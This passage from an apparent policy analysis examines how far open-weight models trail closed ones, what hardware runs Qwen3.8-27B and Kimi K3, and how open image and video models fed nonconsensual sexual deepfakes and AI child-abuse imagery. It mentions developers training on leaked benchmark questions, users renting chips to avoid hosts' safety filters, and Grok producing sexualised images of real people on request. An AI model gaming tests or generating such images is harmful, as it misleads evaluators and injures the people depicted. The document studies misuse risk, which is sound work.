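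Two months later, CAISI measured a shorter lag for another Chinese model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and somewhat closer to the frontier on hacking.

### Public and private questions

The dispute over these numbers is mostly about tests with public questions. A developer can train on leaked questions without noticing, or deliberately train on tasks that closely resemble a popular test. Either way, a model's score rises faster than its ability.

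DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI estimated eight months, using a set of tests it had committed to in advance, two of which were not public.

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
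| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private set | 46% | 63% | 79% |

GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

A wider comparison of 17 tests supports this finding. For each score level, it counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach that score. By spring 2026, the gap was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

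Leakage may not explain all of this, since a test's difficulty also seems to matter. Most leading models now score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for differences between them, whereas PortBench still leaves plenty. On a public set of difficult hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, about as wide a gap as on the private tests.

Private tests also have problems. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower the score. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own cloud machines and checking that it could reproduce the developer's published GPQA result. Some outsiders may also have seen the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and closed models would benefit if their developers were among them.

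Public tests therefore probably understate the lag by several months. This matters for the home-computer estimate because all four of Epoch's measures were public tests, public votes or a composite that drew on them. If the home lag were longer on private tests by the same proportion, it would grow from seven months to a little over a year. This is an extrapolation, and small models could do better or worse than it suggests.

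### When the clock starts, and which way it runs

All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, although its developer has had it for longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and that Anthropic probably had the model behind Claude Fable 5 for about 114 days before releasing it. Counting from the end of training would add roughly four to seven months to the lag. The release date is the right starting point for a defender who wants to know how much warning a public release gives, while the end of training is the right one for measuring how long a capability stays with its developer.

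The lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. A backward-looking lag is the age of the closed models that today's best open model can match, and a forward-looking lag is the time open models will take to match today's best closed model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025. The backward-looking lag in January was therefore 4.3 months. The forward-looking lag in September was the same 4.3 months, but nobody could have measured it then.

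Policymakers mostly need the forward-looking figure, and they have to estimate it from the backward-looking one. That works if the lag is steady, but the evidence on this conflicts. In the 17-test comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They count three eras (early scaling, reasoning models and agents) and measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of each. That took 8.5 months for reasoning models. Among agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six.

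Whether the time really halved depends on whether Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 counts as the first closed model of its era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on the researchers' own tests. If GPT-5.2 is used instead, the time fell by less than a third. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 using different tests, so six months seems the more reliable figure for that pair. In principle, both trends can hold, because open models can catch up with the first agent model quickly while closed developers, who now release a new model every 51 days on average, move further ahead.

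Cloutier and colleagues also urge caution about all such scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

### Whether home hardware is months or years behind

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks personal hardware trails data centres by years. That can be consistent with a lag of 6 to 12 months, because the two claims concern different things.

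In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released the largest of its Qwen 3.8 models, with 2.4 trillion parameters. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights take about 1,200 GiB, which would fill about forty RTX 5090s before counting any cache. Memory on gaming cards is growing far too slowly for one card to hold the model soon. The RTX 5090 has a third more memory than the RTX 4090, and it would take about thirteen more increases of a third to fit the model on one card.

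Epoch instead asked when a home computer could run any model with the same scores. That wait is much shorter, because developers keep fitting more ability into the same number of parameters. Brundage's approach suits a forecaster worried about one set of published weights, while Epoch's suits one worried about a level of ability. Misuse usually depends on the level of ability, since a criminal can use any model that is capable enough.

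The models home users can run still trail the best models at any given moment. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model that ran on a single server was ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that ran on a single graphics card was 23 points below.

### Qwen3.8-27B

Alibaba's Qwen team released a much smaller member of the same family, Qwen3.8-27B, on 14 August 2026. It has 27 billion parameters, exactly Epoch's limit for the RTX 4090, so it is a good test of the 2025 study a year later.

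Qwen's model card compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026. These are the nine text-based tests with scores for both.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole programs) | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| QwenSWEBench (Qwen's own coding test) | 79.0 | 63.8 |
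| CoWorkBench (Qwen's own office-work test) | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 90.3 | 88.8 |

Qwen3.8-27B wins five of the nine tests, but two of those five are Qwen's own. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected faulty tasks and re-ran the other models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus, so the two scores are not from quite the same test. Qwen3.8-27B loses by the most on specialist knowledge, perhaps because a small model can store fewer facts.

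Mark Pesce, in *AI Comes Home*, took these results to mean that home computers were only six months behind the frontier, and after using the model for most of a day he felt it lived up to them. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, thought the model would have competed with the best closed models a year earlier. The GPQA scores are consistent with either view, since Qwen's 89.2% is above the 87% that led Epoch's table in the summer of 2025 and below Opus 4.6's score in February 2026. Given how far DeepSeek's own tests fell short of CAISI's estimate, a lag nearer to a year seems more likely. Both six months and a year are within Epoch's original range.

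### Why a 27-billion-parameter model now has room to think

Qwen3.8-27B needs far less memory than Epoch's formula predicts, because Qwen changed how the model stores earlier text. For long answers, the formula gives 30.6 GiB (13.6 GiB for weights, 15 GiB for cache and 2 GiB for overhead), slightly more than an RTX 5090 has.

Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows. The other 48 keep a running summary of fixed size. In each of the 16 layers, the model stores two sets (the keys and the values) of 4 × 256 numbers for every token:

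16 layers × 2 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token

At one byte per number, 8,000 tokens take about 0.25 GiB of memory, whereas Epoch assumed 6.6 GiB. Twenty thousand tokens take about 0.6 GiB.

The 4-bit file that Willison used is 17 GB, or 15.8 GiB, which is larger than Epoch's formula predicts because it stores about 0.63 bytes per parameter. On an RTX 4090, that file and the overhead leave about 4.5 GiB for the cache, enough for nearly 150,000 tokens. Users report similar results. The hardware seller ZimaSpace describes a user who ran the model on a single RTX 4090 with room for 160,000 tokens, at 47 to 57 tokens a second. For long answers on home computers, a change in the model's design helped more than the move to a bigger card.

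### From the release to a useful answer

A post on Nvidia's forum, *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark* (2026), records that a compressed copy of the model appeared on the afternoon of the release and ran on software that was already two weeks old. However, a fault in the copy cut off every prompt after 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) without warning. An experienced user found the fault by measuring it, but a beginner who pasted in a long contract would have received an answer based only on its first few pages.

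Willison ran the model on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop machine for AI work. Neither is a typical home computer. His program allowed 8,192 tokens by default, almost exactly the length in Epoch's formula, and the model used them all on reasoning about simple requests. After he raised the limit, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, using 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the drawing. He thought it was the best such drawing he had got from a model on his own machine, but that it wasn't worth the wait.

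With reasoning off, the drawing took just over two minutes and was visibly worse. A small web tool he requested worked on the first try with reasoning on, but the version made with reasoning off drew boxes in the wrong places. The model also powered a coding agent, a program that reads files and runs commands on its own. The agent explained how one of his software projects handles logins, then wrote and tested a script he needed.

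His main complaint was speed. He got 15 to 30 tokens a second, against 74 for one of OpenAI's hosted models and 184 for another. Two days after the release, he tried a method in which a part of the model that needs less computation predicts several tokens ahead and the main part checks them. This ran about 72% faster than his first setup.

Willison advised starting with low reasoning effort or none. But in a complaint on the model's download page titled *Horrible model .... Overthink eats all context tokens*, one user reported that the medium and low settings made no difference and that the model still ran out of context on simple tasks.

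Qwen3.8-27B was usable for small coding jobs within about two days of its release for someone who already owned a 24 GB card and knew which settings to change. Most of the wait for that level of ability came before the release, during the 6 to 12 months Alibaba took to reach it in a model of this size.

Pesce wrote that, with models like this one, home computers could run hundreds of millions of AI agents at once. But Epoch requires the whole model to fit on the graphics card, which rules out even some gaming computers. A 16 GB gaming card has 14.9 GiB by Epoch's conversion, less than the 4-bit file alone. One owner of such a card, the RTX 5070 Ti, asked on the download page, *How can I run this well on an RTX 5070 ti?* Heavier compression or the use of ordinary memory would let the model run on that card, but Epoch left out both because they reduce quality or speed.

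## Kimi K3, 2026: weights anyone can download and few can run

Qwen3.8-27B barely fits on a gaming graphics card. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released a few weeks earlier, has about a hundred times as many parameters. Ordinary people could use Kimi K3 from the day it was released, but only on computers owned by someone else.

Moonshot released K3 on its website, apps and API on 16 July 2026. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that it published them that day. The files hold 2.8 trillion parameters and take up 1.56 terabytes, so downloading them over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection takes about 35 hours.

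The scores on Moonshot AI's model card put K3 close to the best closed models of that month. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3, compared with 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, K3 scored 43.5, compared with 53.3 for Fable 5 and 44.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot concedes in the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), that its model still trails the other two overall. CAISI's private tests lowered the standing of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the true gap for K3 may also be wider than these scores suggest.

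### Why the whole model has to stay in memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to small networks called experts, and 92 of its 93 layers contain 896 experts each. When a token reaches one of these layers, a router scores the experts for that token and picks 16 to process it, and the layer combines their results. Two more experts process every token. The next layer then selects its own 16.

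Each expert has about 33 million parameters, so the 82,432 experts together hold about 2.72 trillion. Each token uses 16 of every 896 experts, or about 49 billion parameters. The rest of the model, including the router and the parts that relate each token to earlier text, has about 55 billion parameters and runs for every token. Together, these add up to the 104 billion "activated" parameters on the model card.

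The design saves computation, since a conventional model of K3's size would use all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, 27 times as many as K3 uses. All the experts must still be stored, because the router chooses among them only when a token arrives, and the next token may need different ones.

In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a developer who publishes compressed models under the name qtum describes running about 122,000 tokens of code, English, Chinese and other text through K3 and counting how often the router picked each expert. Only about one expert in 896 received no tokens, but use was very uneven. In layer 40, the least used expert processed 52 tokens and the most used processed 57,948.

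A computer with too little memory can leave some experts on its disk and fetch them as the router picks them. But the experts for one token take up about 26 GB, and a fast consumer drive reads about 7 GB a second. If every expert came from the disk, each token would take nearly four seconds, and a 300-word answer would take about 25 minutes. K3 also writes out its reasoning before every answer, and that would take much longer than the answer itself. Keeping the most often used experts in memory would help, but a usable speed requires nearly the whole model in fast memory.

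### What a server costs to buy and to rent

The smallest practical machine for running the released weights has eight of the largest data-centre chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. It describes the 2,304 GB of memory on eight B300s as barely enough, since the machine needs room for its software and the text it is processing as well as the weights. With the older Nvidia B200, the minimum is sixteen chips.

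Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerator chips for efficiency, because a large group of tightly linked chips can spread out the model's experts and serve many users at once. Nvidia's *Kimi K3* lists ready-made set-ups with 16, 32 or 48 chips, depending on the type of chip.

Nvidia publishes no price for a B300 server, and estimates vary widely. Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing* (2026) gives $550,000 to $650,000 for a complete eight-chip system, while Narahari's *B300 Rental Cost in 2026* (2026) gives $300,000 to $500,000. Both come from companies in the rental business, which have a reason to make buying look expensive. The retailer Exxact quoted $413,237 for one configured server before shipping and tax. Nvidia rates its own version at 14 kilowatts, the full load of nearly eight ordinary American household circuits.

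A private person could afford to rent the hardware, at least for a short time. In October 2026 Thunder Compute found prices from $7.10 to $17.80 per chip per hour, or about $57 to $142 an hour for eight. Narahari uses a market median of $8.31, or about $66 an hour for the server. At that rate, the archive volunteer's $2,000 would pay for 30 hours. However, long-term contracts tie up much of the supply, so a casual customer may not find eight linked chips available.

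The operator also needs considerable skill. A user who ran K3 on sixteen older H200 chips posted an account on Moonshot AI's download page. The vLLM version for K3 loaded about 130 GB onto each chip, when about 98 GB should have been enough, and left no useful room for text. Another program, SGLang, worked after the user fixed a network setting and moved some temporary files. The model took 13 minutes to load and then produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single user.

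Less experienced people made more basic errors. In another discussion on Moonshot AI's page, the publisher of a hardware guide recommended eight H100s, which together hold 640 GB, for a version of K3 that the guide listed at 1,540 GB. The publisher had assumed that the weights came at 16 bits each and would shrink to a quarter of that size, but Moonshot had already trained K3 to work at 4 bits. The user who pointed this out estimated that used graphics cards for K3 would cost at least $350,000, and that sixteen DGX Sparks, which are small Nvidia desktop machines, could run it for about $100,000. The user had seen sixteen Sparks work together but had not yet run K3 on them.

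### The bandwidth limit

Even a machine with enough memory may be too slow. To produce a token, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read each second, so when a model produces one token at a time:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

At 4 bits, or half a byte, K3's 104 billion active parameters take 52 GB. One user of Moonshot AI's download page proposed running the model on a second-hand server with two AMD processors and ordinary memory instead of graphics memory. Such a server has 16 memory channels, each of which can carry 25.6 GB a second, or about 410 GB a second in all:

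410 ÷ 52 ≈ 7.9 tokens per second

That is faster than most people read, but a million tokens would take 35 hours, and K3 can use a lot of tokens. An answer as long as Qwen3.8-27B's best pelican drawing would take 54 minutes.

The user expected 300 to 340 GB a second in practice, which lowers the limit to about six tokens a second. The 52 GB figure is also correct only if every active parameter takes 4 bits. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed models, explains that Moonshot stores only the experts at 4 bits and nearly everything else at 16. The released files therefore require reading about 136 GB per token, and the limit falls to three tokens a second.

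The proposal avoids part of this problem by putting everything except the experts on two old graphics cards. Ordinary memory then has to supply only about 25 GB per token for the experts, which raises the limit again. The user still predicted only 3 to 6 tokens a second, and had not yet built the machine.

Other users disputed the original price estimate of $6,230 to $9,150. One reply put a used 128 GB memory module at about $1,800. Using all 16 channels takes at least 16 modules, which would cost about $29,000 at that price.

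A test on a real server suggests that the formula's limit is optimistic. AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports speeds on a machine with 1.5 TB of memory and one newer AMD processor, which can read up to about 460 GB a second. A 3-bit version of K3 produced 1.7 tokens a second, about a sixth of that limit. The processor probably spent most of its time calculating and unpacking the compressed numbers. AtomicChat attributes the speed to memory bandwidth, but if that were the main constraint, a version half the size should have run about twice as fast, and it ran only 7% faster.

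The formula is therefore best for ruling machines out. If the limit is too low for a task, more efficient software won't help as long as the model produces one token per pass. But software can check several guessed tokens per pass, as Willison did with Qwen3.8-27B, and vLLM raised K3's speed on sixteen data-centre chips from 118 to 370 tokens a second this way. The gain would probably be smaller on a server with ordinary memory, because each guessed token may need its own experts.

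### Compressing a model that is already compressed

LLaMA reached laptops because programmers cut its weights from 16 bits to 4 after the leak. Moonshot released K3 with its weights already at 4 bits, so anyone who wants a smaller file has to go lower, where quality drops faster.

Unsloth's smallest version takes 594 GB, 62% less than the original, and needs at least 610 GB of memory. Given the same text, its most likely next token matches the full model's 78.9% of the time. Unsloth calls this "accuracy", but it measures agreement with the full model, and some of the disagreements may be harmless choices between synonyms. An 861 GB version agrees 90.4% of the time.

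Perplexity (lower is better) rose by 77% in Unsloth's test of the smallest version of K3, and by 40% in qtum's test of the same file on different text. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised LLaMA 7B's perplexity by only 4%. Users of the smallest K3 therefore get a noticeably worse model, although neither K3 test measured how much worse it is at coding or research.

qtum wanted a version that would fit on a machine with 512 GB of memory. Compression alone could not get there without ruining the model, so qtum used the uneven popularity of the experts and deleted the 64 least important ones in every layer. The result takes 503 GiB, and its perplexity was almost the same as that of the version with every expert in place. It is still about four times larger than the memory of the 128 GB MacBook Pro on which Willison ran Qwen.

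Software was also a barrier. When Unsloth and AtomicChat published their files, the main version of llama.cpp could not open them, so users had to download and compile a modified copy.

The speeds for one user vary widely between machines:

| Machine | Version of K3 | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen B300-class chips | As released | 118 | 2.4 hours |
| Sixteen H200 chips | As released | 16.8 | 17 hours |
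| Eight H100 chips and 2 TB of ordinary memory | Experts at about 1.5 bits | 6.8 to 11.5 | 24 to 41 hours |
| Second-hand two-processor server | 4 bits throughout | 8 at most | At least 35 hours |
| Newer one-processor server | 3 bits | 1.7 | 7 days |

### Hosted use and private use

Moonshot's API charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A $29,000 second-hand server running day and night at full capacity would take almost eight years to generate $29,000 worth of output tokens, even with free electricity. Saving money is therefore not a good reason for one person to run K3 privately.

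Hosts can charge so little because they serve many people at once. The sixteen H200 chips produced 16.8 tokens a second for one user but 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests. At $3.99 an hour per chip, the lowest H200 rental price Thunder Compute lists, a million tokens would cost about $1,060 at the first speed and $120 at the second. Moonshot's price is lower still, probably because it uses better chips and keeps them busier.

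In return, users accept the host's own rules and possible logging, and paying by card ties the account to a person. Nvidia, for example, offers K3 on trial under its own terms of service. Such rules can block some work, as they do on closed models. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 10 of 80 tasks in Moonshot's in-house coding test, which includes some security work.

A host can run short of computing power too. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after the launch because it lacked computing power, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

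Open weights weaken each host's control, because a user turned away by one company can try another. K3's licence does little to limit the number of hosts. According to qtum, its obligations apply to hosting businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue and to very large products. Someone who runs K3 on chips rented by the hour can avoid a host's filters altogether, though the rental company still knows who is paying.

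K3 therefore has at least two usability dates. For a person with a phone and a bank card, the hosted date was 16 July 2026, eleven days before the weights came out. For a company that already owned eight B300s and had staff to run them, the private date was 27 July or soon after, since vLLM supported the model on release day. For a person with a single gaming card, K3 has no private date yet, and a smaller model of equal ability will probably run on that card before K3 does.

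The date that matters in a forecast of misuse depends on the request. Someone who wants help with a polite but dishonest letter can use a host from the first day, because the request looks ordinary. Someone whose requests would get an account closed has to find a careless host, rent chips and learn to run them, or wait for the private date. The hosted date is also a poor measure of added risk, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already available as hosted models and were stronger overall.

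### DeepSeek-R1 and the models that shared its name

The same split appeared eighteen months earlier with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. People could use it at once through DeepSeek's website and app. The full model has 671 billion parameters, and Thunder Compute puts its weights at about 670 GB at 8 bits each, slightly more than the 640 GB of GPU memory in a standard server with eight H100s. K3 has four times as many parameters, but its files are only 2.3 times as large because they use fewer bits per parameter.

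Many people nevertheless said they were running R1 on a laptop. Most of them had one of six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek published on the same day. DeepSeek had made these by distillation, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, listed them under the name "deepseek-r1", with only the size to tell them apart.

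The small models gave home users a useful reasoning model months before they could have afforded the hardware for R1. But anyone who believed the laptop reports would have dated R1's private usability to January 2025, when the full model still needed a server. A reliable record has to name the exact file. The files people share as "Kimi K3" now range from Moonshot's original to qtum's copy, which is missing 64 experts from every layer.

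## Stable Diffusion, 2022–2026: an image model that home computers could run from the start

Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, ran on gaming computers from the day Stability AI published it in August 2022, whereas almost nobody could run Kimi K3 at home when its weights came out. People soon used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but the first large measurements of that abuse date from about a year later. Because suitable hardware was already in homes, the case shows how much the other conditions matter.

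### A model that fitted the cards people owned

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that the model used under 10 GB of memory and could generate a 512-by-512-pixel picture in a few seconds. PC Gamer's *Upcoming AI image generator will run on an RTX 3080* reported that it would run on a 10 GB gaming card that many people already owned. By the time of Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, memory use had dropped to 6.9 GB. The company still recommended Nvidia chips and promised better support for AMD cards and Macs without giving a date, so the software was not yet ready for some people with capable computers.

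The release came with a licence that required legal and ethical use, and a filter that removed unwanted pictures. Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust the filter. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that the company's hosted version refused sexual and violent requests, while the downloadable version would not.

OpenAI had released a comparable image model, DALL-E 2, four months earlier, but kept the weights private and ran the model on its own servers. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported removing sexual pictures from the training data, blocking explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checking the finished images, and suspending suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence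 that anyone had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Outsiders cannot see a closed model's logs, so small-scale abuse could have gone unnoticed.

### What appeared after the release

Nonconsensual sexual deepfakes are older than Stable Diffusion. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts that in 2017 journalists found an online community of over 90,000 subscribers who put celebrities' faces on pornographic actors. Before 2022, though, convincing results took skill and time.

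Stable Diffusion made realistic pictures easy to produce, but on its own it was hard to use for depicting private people, who were not in its training data. Early abuse mostly involved celebrities. Other people then made it easier to depict private people.

| Date | Event | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion | 0 |
| September 2022 | A tool comes out for teaching an image model a particular person's likeness | 1 |
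| November 2022 | A site for sharing customised image models opens, and the first model of a celebrity appears there | 3 |
| Spring 2023 | British analysts first see AI-made images of child sexual abuse | 7 to 9 |
| September 2023 | 34 ready-made services draw over 24 million visitors | 13 |
| August 2024 | Black Forest Labs releases Flux, a better open image model | 24 |

Programs with buttons and menus also replaced typed commands. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) dates the two main programs to 2022 and 2023 and credits them with letting people without technical skills customise a model.

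Of the five conditions, the personalisation tools met adaptation and the simple interfaces met software. The ready-made services met nearly all the others, because a customer needed only a web browser. The usability date for this kind of abuse was probably in the autumn of 2022 for someone with a gaming card and some patience. For someone with a phone and no skills it was 2023, when, according to Indicator (2025), it became easy for anyone to target any woman.

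Many people who want such images still do not make them themselves. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 41 days of posts on one anonymous forum in early 2026 and found that most activity consisted of people without the skills posting requests and a small group with the hardware and experience fulfilling them for free. The most prolific member made 780 of the 24,105 items in the study. A count of people able to run a model would therefore miss most of those who can obtain its output.

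### What the counts measure

No one can count the images people make on their own machines. The published figures instead measure things that should rise and fall with abuse, such as visits, downloads and reports, and each has its own gaps.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Graphika, a company that studies online networks. Its report *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023) gave over 24 million unique visitors to 34 services in September 2023. The number is a web-traffic firm's estimate of visitors rather than images, so it includes people who left without making any. If the firm added up the visitors to each site, anyone who visited several was counted more than once. The estimate leaves out people who reached the services through messaging apps or ran a model at home.

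One month's traffic cannot show growth either. To measure growth, Lakatos counted posts and comments on two social networks that linked to such services. There were 1,280 in 2022 and over 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023, about 33 times as many per month. But this count measures the services' advertising, which can grow faster than their use.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that the largest site for sharing customised image models had 34,439 models that their creators had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Many of the people depicted were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Of 2,083 models from two sites that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

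Download counts do not show how many images people made, since someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. Not every such model is meant for sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to leave such tags out. Hawkins and colleagues also could not see models that people shared privately.

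Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 231,252 models from the same site and estimated that about 15% of the add-on models, some 33,000, imitated real individuals. That is close to the Oxford count, though it relies on the site's own marker for real people rather than creators' tags. They also examined 40 million images that users had posted there. The share rated above the mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Most of those images may not show real people, and the ratings come partly from software that misjudges pictures of women more often.

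### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Child-protection bodies keep the longest records, although these cover only abuse that involves children. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. These figures are for reports rather than images, and they include other kinds of exploitation, such as written guides to grooming.

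Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material, look at each item. The IWF's counts are smaller and more carefully defined, but the trend depends heavily on the unit counted.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
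| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold |
| AI still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

The report counts come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the video counts from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The 2024 figures marked "about" follow from the 14% rise given in IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). Depending on the count used, AI material more than doubled, barely grew or rose very sharply. Still images seem to have become less common in the IWF's records while image models were improving.

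That fall probably does not mean that abuse fell. Euronews (2026) reports that IWF analysts label material as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim identifies it as AI, or if its creator left information about how it was made. As models make fewer mistakes, analysts will recognise a smaller share of their output. The count of stills also jumped again soon afterwards. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (4,586 in the IWF's annual data).

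AI images also remain a small share of the total, at about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) found that a confidential helpline had confirmed more faked images of young people in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That count includes images manipulated without AI, and it depends on how many young people know about the helpline.

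These records all lag behind the abuse, because someone has to make an image and share it where others can find it before a victim, company or analyst can notice it. The abuse therefore began by spring 2023, when the IWF first saw it, and probably earlier.

### Video, 2025–2026

Open video models went through the same sequence, apparently faster. Stability AI released Stable Video Diffusion in November 2023, and several stronger open models followed, including Tencent's HunyuanVideo in December 2024 and Alibaba's Wan 2.1 in February 2025.

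In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models by searching for their names on sites that separate sexual content from the rest. Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual video models on the main sharing site and its archive, and for 94% of the sexual videos on the sharing site. On three sexual Reddit forums, Stable Video Diffusion had 46% of mentions and Wan had 40%. These shares cover all sexual content, including content that depicts no real person, and a mention of a model does not prove that anyone used it.

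The forum study by Cui and colleagues examined the abusive material itself. Of the 24,105 items, 8,203 were videos, and detection software attributed 66.5% of those to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic still images to the Stable Diffusion family, more than three years after its first release. The software picks the most likely source for each file and can be wrong. Still, two studies using different methods found that a few open models produce most of the material.

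Wan was therefore dominant no more than nine months after its release. The IWF (2025) found two AI videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, which suggests that the wider change came sooner. The IWF does not record which models made the videos, so the match in timing is only suggestive. For still images, about thirteen months passed between the release of Stable Diffusion and the first large traffic figure.

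Hardware may have slowed video a little. Cui and colleagues say local generation needs 8 GB of memory for images and 24 GB for Wan 2.1, and they consider 24 GB out of reach for many users. But gaming cards with that much memory had been on sale for years by then. Software made more difference, since better settings could cut the time to generate one clip on consumer hardware from 50 minutes to 5. Video probably moved faster than images had because the sharing sites, interfaces and communities built around still images already existed by 2025.

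Newer tools need fewer photographs of a person, which may also have widened the range of victims. On the forum, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The comparison overstates the change because the earlier research included a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets. The software that sorted people into the two groups was also right only 88% of the time.

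### A closed model with the same problem

In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot, which anyone on the social network X could prompt in a public reply. Within weeks, people were using it to make sexualised pictures of others. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That estimate averages more than 11,000 an hour, which is higher than the peak Kamachee and colleagues cite, so the two figures must have used different methods or different definitions of "sexualised".

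To measure what continued after the scandal, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. Software flagged 2,643 as sexualised images of real people made on request. Human checks lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or 3% of those examined. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. The sample excludes private use of Grok.

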